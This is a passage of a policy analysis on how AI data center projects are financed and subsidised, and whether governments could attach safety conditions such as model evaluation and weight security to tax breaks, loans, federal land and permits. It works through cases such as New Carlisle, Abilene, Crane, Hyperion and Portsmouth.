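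Hyperscalers would probably build nearly as much without public support, perhaps delaying their least promising sites. They can also slow down without going bankrupt. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over the year to September, so it could stop burning cash by cutting capital spending by about a fifth. Chief executive Andy Jassy instead expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

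If the others do the same, the group will rely more on investors. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash, according to the Italian news site LaC News24 (2026). Such a shortfall would give lenders more influence over them, but a government would gain influence only if it offered money that lenders would not.

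### Neoclouds live on borrowed money

A neocloud usually signs a customer to rent computing for several years, then borrows against that contract and the chips. When Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, announced a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft in September 2025, it said it would borrow against the contract on terms that reflected Microsoft's creditworthiness. Microsoft's promise to pay served much the same purpose as a government guarantee.

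This arrangement leaves neoclouds dependent on a few customers. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, disclosed before its 2025 stock market listing that Microsoft had provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. It has since signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta, which make it less dependent on Microsoft, but it still relies on a few companies that also build or rent computing elsewhere.

CoreWeave's debt is also expensive. In May 2025 it agreed to pay 9.25% on five-year bonds, well above the rate Microsoft paid in October 2026, even on 40-year debt. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave had revenue of $1.36 billion and operating income of $52 million, about a sixth of the roughly $311 million it paid in interest. It therefore needed lenders and shareholders to keep supplying money. This does not prove that the business is unsound, because companies that grow this fast often pay for chips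 before the chips earn anything.

Most of the public support neoclouds receive is tax relief that other data center companies also get. Without it, a 6% state tax on $10 billion of chips would cost CoreWeave $600 million, nearly three years of operating income at the rate it earned in that quarter. CoreWeave could charge more in new contracts, but it might be unable to raise prices in existing ones. Expensing helps a loss-making neocloud less than it helps a hyperscaler, because a company with little taxable profit has little tax to postpone.

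A loan guarantee would be worth much more to a neocloud than a tax break. If it cut the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 9% to 6%, the borrower would save about $300 million a year until it began repaying the principal. A hyperscaler that already borrows at about 6% would gain almost nothing. A government that wanted leverage over neoclouds would therefore do better to offer credit support than more tax relief.

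Oracle falls between the two groups. It has a large older software business, but it has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI and others. It does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Unveils $25 Billion Debt Spree To Fuel AI Dominance* (2026). In October, it promised investors that it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. That limit may make tax relief or cheap public credit more useful to Oracle than before.

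### Labs depend on investors and landlords

Labs have committed most of their future spending to the companies that rent them computing power. In November 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end the year with annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $20 billion. The commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue, so OpenAI could meet them only if its revenue grew enormously or investors covered the difference.

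Anthropic's commitments were smaller but followed the same pattern. That same month, the company agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Its suppliers also profit when its valuation rises. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion that came mainly from its stake in Anthropic. The gain was not in cash, and Amazon would have to report a loss if the stake's value fell.

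SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer SpaceXAI, is using private credit to finance AI hardware. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, which will pay about $40 billion in principal, Reuters reported. SpaceX arranged the deal even though the cost of insuring its debt against default had recently reached a record high.

If public support disappeared, the companies that lease computing to a lab would try to pass on the cost. On the middle estimate, support worth 3% of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in computing commitments would be $42 billion over eight years, or a little over $5 billion a year. This is a rough upper estimate, since some of the computing will be abroad and the 3% is itself uncertain. A lab with eager investors could pay this. The greater danger is that a company leasing computing to the lab would be unable to borrow, and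 the computing would arrive late or not at all.

### The dispute over a federal backstop for OpenAI

OpenAI's financing became a political issue after its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference on November 5, 2025, that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help pay for its chips. Asked what governments might do, she mentioned a "backstop", a guarantee that would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more for each dollar its investors put in. Taxpayers would have borne some of the losses if the borrower could not repay the loans.

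Friar withdrew the remark that night. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her choice of word had muddied her point. She said she had meant that American strength in technology would require both private companies and the government to play their part.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he did not think anyone had asked for a bailout, and that the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier.

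Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He argued that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that OpenAI should be allowed to fail. He acknowledged that the company had discussed loan guarantees with the government, but only for chip factories in the United States.

Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked Washington for help. In an October 27 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, it proposed extending a 35% federal tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, server makers and parts for the electric grid, and providing grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers in the AI supply chain. The letter does not contradict Altman, since OpenAI requested guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers. But the distinction matters less to taxpayers than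 to OpenAI's reputation, because the tax credit could also have cost taxpayers a great deal.

If the credit had covered the full cost of a typical site, it would have been worth about $15.4 billion per gigawatt. A 7% sales-tax exemption on the same site's hardware saves about $2.1 billion. A credit that large would have given Congress far more leverage, even over hyperscalers, than any existing tax break does.

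Private investors kept funding the industry in 2026 despite the White House's refusal. Smith and colleagues found that hyperscalers and data center developers had raised more than $313 billion through investment-grade bonds that year by late October, almost three times the total for 2025. But mainly strong borrowers and projects with strong tenants can issue such bonds. CNA still described OpenAI as unprofitable in October 2026, so it remained unclear who would bear the losses if its growth stalled.

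### How dependence changes with credit conditions

A company's dependence on public support can change quickly even if the support stays the same. When investors are eager to lend, a government guarantee saves a neocloud a few percentage points of interest on money it could borrow without one, but if investors become wary, the guarantee may be its only way to borrow.

By October 2026, investors had become more selective. Before Microsoft's sale, no top-rated hyperscaler had sold bonds in the American market for nearly three months, and worries about AI profits had caused losses on riskier technology debt. Investors had at times demanded higher returns, and benchmark interest rates had also risen, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft eyes to raise at least $25 billion in first US bond* (2026). Jack Janasiewicz, a portfolio strategist at Natixis, told Smith and colleagues that the market was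 open, "but not for everybody".

The table shows the results of the same test for each group in three kinds of market. The entries are judgments based on the finances described above, not forecasts.

| If public support vanished | Investors are eager | Investors are selective | Lenders avoid AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Builds the same | Builds nearly the same | Builds later, from its own cash flow |
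| Neocloud | Builds slightly less | Builds later | May be unable to refinance its debts |
| Lab | Pays higher rent | Waits longer for computing | May have to shrink, merge or seek a rescue |

Whether a neocloud survives a bad year also depends on when its loans come due. One with a five-year fixed-rate loan can survive, but one that must refinance that year may fail even if its customers are still paying. Chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a lender may refuse to renew a loan for the full amount still owed.

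A downturn could therefore give a government leverage it otherwise lacks. In the earlier worked example, a developer refused to delay its next model by six months in return for a tax exemption. A developer that could not otherwise pay for its computing might accept the same delay in exchange for a rescue. But the government would have to provide enough money to keep the company operating during the delay, because the new model would earn nothing until its release.

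### Preparing conditions before a crisis

Rescues happen fast, so officials who want safety conditions need to write them in advance. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed within days to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80%. The following March, AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses under contracts it had signed before the rescue. Officials objected but concluded they had no legal way to stop the payments. Officials rescuing an AI developer over a weekend would be even less likely to work out how to secure its model weights or who should test its models.

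They could instead prepare a standard loan agreement that required outside evaluation and incident reporting from the first day, set a deadline for stronger security, and required the developer's consent before the lender released any money. Congress would also need to decide which agency could lend and whether that agency could enforce terms unrelated to repayment. But if the agreement were published, private lenders might take it as a sign that the government would rescue AI companies, and lend more recklessly.

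The main objection to this plan is that a government in a crisis may be unable to refuse a rescue. If a large developer's failure would also bring down its landlords, their lenders and perhaps a power company that had built plants for them, officials could hardly let it fail for rejecting a safety condition. The developer would know this, so it would not believe a threat to withhold support. It could also argue that the condition would delay the rescue or scare off private investors.

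Sacks's argument that other developers would replace a failed one is convincing if one company fails because of its own mistakes. A rival could then buy its chips and hire its staff, and the government could hold out for the terms it wanted. The argument is much less convincing if lenders abandon the whole industry at once, because potential buyers would be short of money too.

Officials can sometimes bargain with a company even when it matters a great deal to the economy, as they did during the car industry's crisis. In March 2009, the Obama administration rejected General Motors' restructuring plan and pushed out its chief executive. GM entered bankruptcy that June, but government money kept its factories running. Officials could press GM hard because they had found a way to let its owners lose their investment without closing the business.

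An AI developer would need a similar plan for keeping its servers running and protecting its weights during bankruptcy. Without one, a court might treat the weights as property to sell to repay creditors, at a time when the company had the least money to guard them.

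## Who receives the support and whether conditions reach the model developer

Governments usually support the company that owns a building, buys the chips or runs a power plant, and often a different company trains the models. In that case, whether the developer benefits from the support or is bound by its conditions depends on pass-through, which is how much of a benefit or condition the legal recipient passes on to another company through prices or contracts.

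### New Carlisle: Amazon gets the tax relief and Anthropic uses the chips

Indiana gave Amazon's New Carlisle campus a 50-year exemption from sales tax, and Smith and Bonilla Muñiz found that Amazon reported about $611 million in exemptions over two years. St. Joseph County also reduced the campus's property tax, which cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026, according to Indiana Public Media's *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers*. The county expects to collect about $1.4 million a year in property tax on the equipment in each building and to waive about $7.2 million. If the waived amount is also yearly, as the half-year total suggests, the roughly 32 planned buildings would save Amazon about $230 million a year.

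Angelo reported that Good Jobs First puts the total at $8.2 billion over several decades, with roughly half from the state exemption. The state share looks too low, because Amazon's exemptions would pass $4 billion in about seven years at the rate it claimed them in 2025.

Randy Figg, a county councilor who voted for Amazon's property tax relief in 2024, now regrets it. Economic development officials had indicated that Amazon would walk away without the relief, which he no longer believes. Microsoft is planning a campus in the same county without a local abatement, but this is weak evidence of what Amazon would have done two years earlier, because Microsoft had already announced that it would not seek local abatements for any of its projects. Figg and three colleagues asked Amazon to reconsider the terms, and Amazon declined. The county would presumably need Amazon's agreement to add a safety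 condition too.

Anthropic receives none of this tax relief directly. Amazon announced that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technology and will get up to 5 gigawatts of capacity to train and run its models. The two companies also collaborate on Project Rainier, a very large cluster of Amazon's own chips that includes the New Carlisle site. It is unclear which versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, were trained on the chips in Indiana. A state that set a condition on "models trained at New Carlisle" would have to rely on Anthropic to tell it which models those were.

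Amazon invests in Anthropic as well as providing it with data center space. It had already invested $8 billion when it promised another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more later. This investment probably gives Amazon some influence over Anthropic, but it also gives Amazon a reason not to slow Anthropic down.

### Abilene: two contracts between the builder and OpenAI

Lancium owns the Abilene campus and leases part of it to Crusoe, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Expansion on the Lancium Clean Campus with Project Radiance* (2025). The city's tax agreements are with those two companies, so a condition in them would reach OpenAI only if it were also written into Oracle's lease on the buildings and Oracle's contract to sell computing to OpenAI.

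Public descriptions of the project obscure this chain. Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026) describes the 85% abatement as going to Stargate, OpenAI's building program. In *Mid-Sized and Mighty* (2026), Oracle calls the campus its own data center project. Oracle also estimated that Abilene would receive $30 million a year and 1,000 long-term jobs. The city could enforce those figures only if they also appear in an agreement it has signed.

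When the city and county announced in March 2025 that they had approved the eight-building expansion, not all the companies involved had formally confirmed who the tenants would be. To apply a condition to the developer, officials would have had to insist on knowing the final user first or write terms that bound any tenant.

OpenAI had more than half a dozen other American sites under development when it dropped its plan to enlarge the Abilene site in March 2026, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP News, *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). A developer with so many sites can refuse a condition on one of them and expand elsewhere. But Crusoe, the site's builder, announced Microsoft as the new customer later the same month. A builder that can replace a customer so quickly could insist on a condition even at the risk of losing the customer, although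 the replacement might not be a frontier developer.

### Crane: a federal loan to a power company

Constellation, a power company, is using a federal loan of up to $1 billion to restart the Crane Clean Energy Center, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the loan would help America "win the AI race", according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025), but Constellation does not train frontier models.

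Microsoft will buy the plant's output for 20 years. According to McGuireWoods, a law firm that advised Constellation, Microsoft wants to match the power its data centers use on the PJM grid, which covers much of the Mid-Atlantic, with carbon-free energy. The reactor will therefore feed the general grid, and Microsoft will count its output against what the data centers consume. Microsoft also rents computing power to labs, so any benefit to a lab would come through a separate contract with Microsoft.

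Microsoft probably gains little from the loan, because its power contract came first. American Nuclear Society's *Crane restart boosted by $1B LPO loan* dates the contract to September 2024, 14 months before the loan closed. Unless the contract ties the price of power to Constellation's borrowing costs, Constellation keeps whatever the loan saves it.

Even if Constellation passed on everything it saved from the loan, the price of power would fall only slightly. Lowering its interest rate by one percentage point would save the company $10 million a year on $1 billion of borrowing. An 835-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so the saving would be about 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

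A safety condition on this loan would have the same timing problem. Constellation could not change its contract with Microsoft on its own, so the department would have had to offer the loan before the two companies signed. Constellation might also have refused, since a borrower with a strong balance sheet can usually find other lenders, and Constellation (2025) credited its strong balance sheet for the unusually quick closing. The department may keep some influence after closing, because Constellation can draw the money until September 2030, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *DOE loan for TMI restart*. But the department could use that influence only to enforce terms already in the loan agreement.

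### Hyperion: recipient and developer in one group

At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the company that benefits also trains the models. The tax breaks go to Laidley LLC, a Delaware-registered company that turned out to be an affiliate of Meta, according to Angelo. The most valuable part of the tax breaks covers the GPUs, which Meta will use itself, so a condition attached to them would not have to pass through a contract with an outside customer.

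The buildings belong to a joint venture that Meta formed in October 2025 with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, which also invested in Abilene. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. The venture also owns long-lived equipment such as power and cooling systems, and Meta leases the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. This spreads the cost of construction, but Meta still decides what the computers do, so the venture does not stand between Louisiana and the developer.

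Most of the benefit is still to come. By mid-September 2026, all data center developers in Louisiana had claimed a total of just $39 million under the exemption, according to KPEL's *Landry Adds Data Center Tax Break Conditions for Future Louisiana Deals*. That is about 1% of the $3.3 billion that Meta alone could save. The cost of Meta's Hyperion project has grown from $10 billion to $50 billion. Meta therefore has a lot to lose if it breaks its promises, but the law requires only a sworn statement that a project will create 50 permanent jobs and that the company intends to invest $200 million. Louisiana has since added terms for future deals, but these may not apply to Hyperion.

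SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, wants similar support for a $24 billion data center in Starbase, Texas, that it would build, own and operate itself. A condition on that support could also bind the developer's owner directly. But *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX's hometown* (Hiar and Webb, 2026) reported that two of the three city commissioners who would grant the property tax abatement are SpaceX executives. They are unlikely to demand much from their employer in return.

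### When the recipient keeps the benefit

Suppose a landlord owns the only site that can deliver a gigawatt of power this year, and labs would pay up to $1.5 billion a year to rent it. If the state cuts the landlord's tax by $100 million a year, the landlord has no reason to lower the rent, because labs would still pay $1.5 billion. If many similar sites stood empty and got the same tax cut, their owners would undercut each other until most of the savings reached the tenants.

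In a competitive market, economists estimate the tenants' share of a subsidy as

tenants' share = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

where *s* is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%, and *d* is the percentage by which demand falls. Suppose *d* is 0.8. If builders can add little capacity in a year, so that *s* is only 0.2, tenants get 20% of the subsidy. If *s* rises to 2.4 once builders have had time to add power and chips, tenants get 75%. On the $420 million exemption in the earlier worked example, that would be $84 million in a shortage and $315 million later. These values are illustrative. Long contracts can also delay pass-through, since a tenant with a fixed rent gains nothing until it renegotiates.

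*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Collinson and Ganong, who found that when the government made housing vouchers more generous across the board, rents rose with little improvement in the homes or neighborhoods. A lab renting scarce computing may be in a similar position to those tenants, though labs can negotiate much harder than most tenants can.

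Xu and colleagues also built a formal model of an AI subsidy. In it, a developer sells access to an AI model, a business customer adapts that model for its own users, and a rival later releases its own model. The government pays the customer a fixed amount for each use of a model. The developer can respond by changing its fee and sharing less of the information that helps the customer adapt the model.

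The subsidy can leave the customer worse off. Without it, the developer may charge a low fee so that the customer gains experience with its model and stays when the rival arrives. The subsidy increases use, which can make a high fee more profitable even though the customer learns less. In one illustrative example, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5, so switching from the low fee to the high one raises the customer's net cost from 0.8 to 2.0.

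This happens only when the customer learns to use the AI model at certain rates. At other rates, a small subsidy benefits both developers, the customer and the customer's users, before counting the cost to the government. The increase is so large partly because the economic model allows only two fee levels in the first period.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) considers a single model provider and two competing businesses. The businesses pay the provider to train its model further on their own data, then pay again to use the result. In this setup, a subsidy for computing helps consumers only when the costs of computing and preparing data are fairly low. In some of these cases, the provider and both businesses gain too.

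In both economic models, the developer sells a finished AI model to customers that adapt it. A lab that rents a data center is instead the buyer, so the economic models cannot predict how much of Amazon's tax relief reaches Anthropic. They are still a reason to examine how a seller changes its prices before assuming that a subsidy to the seller helps its customers.

### Writing a condition into the contracts

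A landlord that keeps the benefit can still pass a condition on to its tenant, because it would lose the exemption if the condition weren't met. In the earlier worked example, a landlord could cut its tenant's rent by $150 million to cover the outside evaluations and still keep most of the $420 million exemption. Together, the two companies weigh the cost of the condition against the value of the exemption, as a single company would.

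To make the condition bind the developer, the government would require the recipient to put the same terms into its contract with the next company, and so on down the chain to the developer. Defense contractors already pass some security rules to their subcontractors this way. Local deals for data centers are often far less demanding. *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026) found that about half of 53 local tax agreements in the state included no job requirements, and the rest guaranteed just 465 jobs in total.

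A cloud provider can most easily pass government conditions on to a developer before the two sign a contract. Amazon and Anthropic already have a long-term agreement, so Amazon would probably have to offer something in return for new terms. Amazon might also hesitate to press a customer as large as Anthropic, which could take its future business elsewhere.

Anthropic has other suppliers. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York with the computing company Fluidstack. In September 2026, it announced plans to spend $45 billion renting computing at a site in West Virginia, according to *Anthropic schließt Milliarden-Deal mit Nvidia-Partner* (the Italian news site stol.it). West Virginia grants its equipment exemption automatically, so officials there could not use it to bargain with Anthropic. Anthropic's $100 billion commitment to Amazon makes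 it harder to leave Amazon altogether, but Anthropic could still move its most sensitive training away from New Carlisle.

### What each company could certify

A landlord can check who enters its building, but even a well-written contract cannot enable it to judge everything its tenant does. A lab has good reason to keep its landlord away from training data and model weights, because letting the landlord inspect training runs would give more people a chance to steal the model. That would undermine one of the aims of a safety condition.

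The table gives rough judgments of what each company could honestly certify. Amazon fills the first two roles at New Carlisle, while Crusoe and Oracle split them at Abilene.

| Conduct | Owner of the site | Company that runs the chips | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Guards, locks and entry records | Access to the machines | Security at its own offices |
| Who uses the chips | Its direct tenant | Its customers and how much computing each rents | Which teams and projects use them |
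| Protection of model weights | Protection against break-ins | Security of the hardware and network | Staff access and copies held elsewhere |
| Testing and outside evaluation | Nothing | Nothing | Tests, results and evaluators' access |
| Incident reporting | Break-ins at the site | Attacks on its systems | Failures of the model or its safeguards |
| Pace of training and release | Total power use | Rough patterns of chip use | When runs start and models go on sale |

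A state could therefore ask Amazon to certify the security of its New Carlisle data center and name the main users of the chips there. This would be useful even without Anthropic's cooperation, because a thief can steal a model's weights from a badly guarded data center no matter how carefully the developer tests the model.

For testing and release decisions, the state would need evidence from the developer. It could require Amazon to collect a certificate from an independent evaluator, and Amazon would then only need to check that the certificate was genuine and current. The state could also require Anthropic to sign a separate agreement with the state as a condition of the exemption. Officials could then question Anthropic directly and sue it if it broke the agreement.

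Under either arrangement, Amazon could lose its exemption because of conduct it does not control. Amazon would probably ask Anthropic to cover the loss if Anthropic broke the condition. If Anthropic agreed, it would have a strong reason to comply, even though Amazon received the tax relief.

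## Federal land, permits and power approvals

Governments can also help developers build sooner by leasing them land, speeding up permits or moving them forward in the queue for power. Even if a company pays full market rent for federal land, opening a data center a year earlier can be worth more to it than a sales-tax exemption. This gives a government leverage only if its help saves that time. The Energy Department has chosen companies to build on several of its sites, and the earliest opening date any of them has given is 2028.

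### What a year is worth

Epoch AI puts the typical cost of one gigawatt of computing at $44 billion, including $30 billion for hardware. Exempting the hardware from a 6% sales tax would save $1.8 billion.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much revenue a gigawatt of computing can bring in. The company ended 2025 with about 1.9 gigawatts and annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for each gigawatt would cost about $0.5 billion.

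If the chips arrive but sit idle for a year because the site has no power, the company forgoes about $10 billion. It cannot fully make this up later, because chips lose value as newer ones appear. The exemption would make up for only about two months of waiting.

The delay costs much less if the company learns of it before ordering anything, because it can postpone its spending too. If the hardware lasts five years and everything else lasts 20, depreciation is $6.7 billion a year. Subtracting depreciation and electricity leaves $3.3 billion, and a year's interest at 7% on the full $44 billion would take nearly all of that.

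| For one gigawatt of computing | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| 6% sales-tax exemption on the first set of hardware | $1.8 billion |
| A year gained when the chips are already waiting | About $10 billion |
| A year gained when the company has bought nothing | About $0.2 billion |

These estimates are rough. OpenAI used only about half of its computing to serve customers, so a site used entirely for that purpose might earn twice as much, which would make a year far more valuable in both cases. The table also leaves out the advantage of releasing a better model before competitors do.

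The exemption can also be worth more than $1.8 billion. A planned campus in Paducah, Kentucky, will cost $100 billion, and its developer expects to spend 70% of that on equipment, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). Exempting the equipment from a 6% tax would save $4.2 billion. The campus will have at least 1.2 gigawatts of computing, so the saving could be as much as $3.5 billion per gigawatt, which is about the loss from leaving the chips idle for four months.

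A government therefore has much more to offer to a company that has already spent its money and is waiting for one last approval than to one that is still comparing sites.

### What Anthropic asked for

Developers' requests suggest that they value speed. In its 2025 paper on building AI in America, Anthropic estimated that training a single frontier model would take a 2-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. It expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The company asked the government to open federal land to data centers, shorten environmental reviews and speed up the approval of transmission lines and grid connections.

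A company seeking government help has reason to stress how urgently it needs that help, and Anthropic has since obtained a lot of computing capacity without federal land, including at New Carlisle. Still, the paper shows what a government could offer Anthropic in a negotiation. The Institute for Progress's proposal for Special Compute Zones centers on much the same list of measures.

### The Biden order

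President Biden came close to such a bargain in an executive order of January 14, 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. The Defense and Energy departments would each try to find at least three sites that companies could lease for data centers capable of training frontier models. The Interior Department would look for land where companies could build clean power plants to supply the data centers.

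Companies would compete for the sites with applications describing the training planned there and the security around it. The departments would choose winners by the end of June 2025, and agencies would try to issue every construction permit before the end of that year. Lessees would aim to start building by January 2026 and to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

In return, lessees would have to accept several terms:

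- **Security.** They would follow federal standards for digital, physical and supply-chain security. The standards would protect model weights that anyone developed, used or stored at the site.
- **Model evaluation.** A data center's owner or operator would sign a memorandum with the federal AI Safety Institute to help it study and evaluate the models there. Owners and operators would also take part in regular assessments of what those models meant for national security.
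- **Clean power.** They would obtain enough new clean generation to match the data center's use hour by hour.
- **Cost.** They would pay fair market rent, as well as the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and eventually dismantling the site.

The first two terms cover three of the five kinds of conduct at issue: securing weights, testing models and letting outsiders evaluate them. The order had no terms on incident reporting or the pace of training. It set no standard a model had to pass, and the memorandum would not have let the institute delay a release.

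The evaluation term could have run into the pass-through problem, because it covered every model at the site but bound the company that owned or operated the data center, which might be only the developer's landlord. The departments could also leave terms out, since Biden's order required the terms only as far as the law allowed and the public interest justified.

Evaluation would have cost little compared with the value of the time saved. In the earlier worked example, it cost $30 million a year, while gaining a year when chips are already waiting is worth about $10 billion per gigawatt. The clean power term could have cost far more, because a condition that slows construction reduces the time saved. If clean plants took a year longer to build than gas plants, the delay would have cancelled out a year saved on permits.

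### The Trump order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The Energy Department sought developers for Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Paducah only after that, so no company had to decide whether to accept Biden's terms to get one of those sites.

| Subject | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
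|---|---|---|
| Who offers land | Defense and Energy, with Interior offering land for clean power | Interior and Energy, with Defense leasing land on military bases |
| Who qualifies | Winners of a competition to build data centers that can train frontier models | Any data center project with $500 million committed or over 100 megawatts of new demand, and others that officials designate |
| Security | Federal standards, including protection of model weights | No standards for models; leases on bases must allow for military security |
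| Model evaluation | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | No clean power rule; faster approvals for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Cost | Lessee pays everything, including market rent | No cost terms; possible loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives |
| Timetable | Full operation by the end of 2027 | None for data centers |
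| Faster permits | For federal sites | For federal and private land |

The last row matters most for leverage. Biden's order offered faster permits only to companies that leased a federal site and accepted the lease terms. Trump's order directs the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits for qualifying projects wherever they are. A frontier campus easily exceeds the 100-megawatt threshold, so it qualifies without making any commitments.

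Trump's order still leaves officials some discretion. The Commerce Department advises on which companies should get federal sites, and military departments lease land competitively. The order doesn't forbid departments from adding their own terms to leases, and the Energy Department has done so. It required applicants for Paducah to pay for, build, run and eventually dismantle their projects, and to arrange their own grid connections, according to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*. Much of Biden's cost term therefore remained in a contract after Trump had revoked Biden's order.

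An evaluation term could return the same way, if the law allows it. The department solicited offers for Paducah under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and a 1993 law that lets it lease property it no longer needs. A lessee might argue that neither law lets a landlord supervise AI models, but it would have a harder time objecting to a term about guarding what is stored on the site.

### What followed at the federal sites

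In April 2025, the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible homes for data centers. In July it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as the first four. Its largest data center project is at a former uranium plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, which is not one of those four.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 8 gigawatts of computing, partly on private land | Department still completing its lease in August 2026; first phase due in 2028 |
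| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | At least 1.2 gigawatts of computing | Final documents not signed when announced in July 2026; completion due in 2031 or 2032 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Negotiating a lease in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department turned down all proposals for now in August 2026 |

At Savannah River, the department's nuclear security agency picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases. Amentum would build about 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, starting with gas and moving to nuclear power. According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, the agency stressed that it had not yet awarded a lease, which would also depend on permits and safety and security reviews.

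At Oak Ridge, the department had offered two parcels and received proposals by December 2025. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that it then decided to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah. A spokesman gave no other reason for scaling back at Oak Ridge and did not rule out data centers there later. The decision shows that the department can turn companies away when it has better options.

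Idaho is also negotiating over a separate program of nuclear campuses, which may include data centers. On December 1, 2026, the department announced it would draft agreements with Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee first, while the Idaho governor's office said its talks were continuing, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026).

The armed forces have offered land too. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers at five bases, including Edwards in California. But an invitation is an early step. The Energy Department took almost nine months to name a developer for its Paducah site after requesting offers, and about ten for Savannah River.

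### Federal sites compared with private land

The Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River sites would together have about 10 gigawatts of computing, roughly five times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But companies have built the capacity they now use on private land. New Carlisle had more than a gigawatt about two years after the county approved Amazon's tax relief in 2024. Paducah will be only slightly larger, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) projects that construction will finish five years after the department chose the developers.

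The comparison is a little unfair to Paducah, because NextEra will also build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage there, and parts of the campus may open before 2031. The site also has transmission lines, fiber, a water treatment plant and plenty of land. But there is no evidence so far that a company gets computing sooner by leasing land from the Energy Department than by buying private land.

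Building on federal land does not exempt a company from state oversight. Kentucky's utility regulator must approve the agreement to supply the Paducah site with power, and it could reject the agreement or change its terms even though the federal government owns the land.

### The Portsmouth lease

Portsmouth was probably the government's best chance so far to ask a frontier developer for something. On August 17, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that SB Energy, which SoftBank mostly owns, would build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. In *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, Lilly (2026) called it the first campus OpenAI would lease directly. A government condition would therefore have had to pass through only one contract to reach OpenAI, compared with two at Abilene.

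The timing also favored the government. Nine days after the announcement, Pounds reported that the Energy Department was still completing its own lease. OpenAI had already committed, and officials could have refused to sign until SB Energy and OpenAI accepted terms on security and testing.

But the government also wanted the campus. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reported that the commerce and energy secretaries were deeply involved in the project. A trade deal with Japan was to pay for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power there, according to *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (Steffen, 2026). A threat to hold up the lease would therefore have been hard to believe. Part of the campus is also on private land, where SB Energy could have started work without the department.

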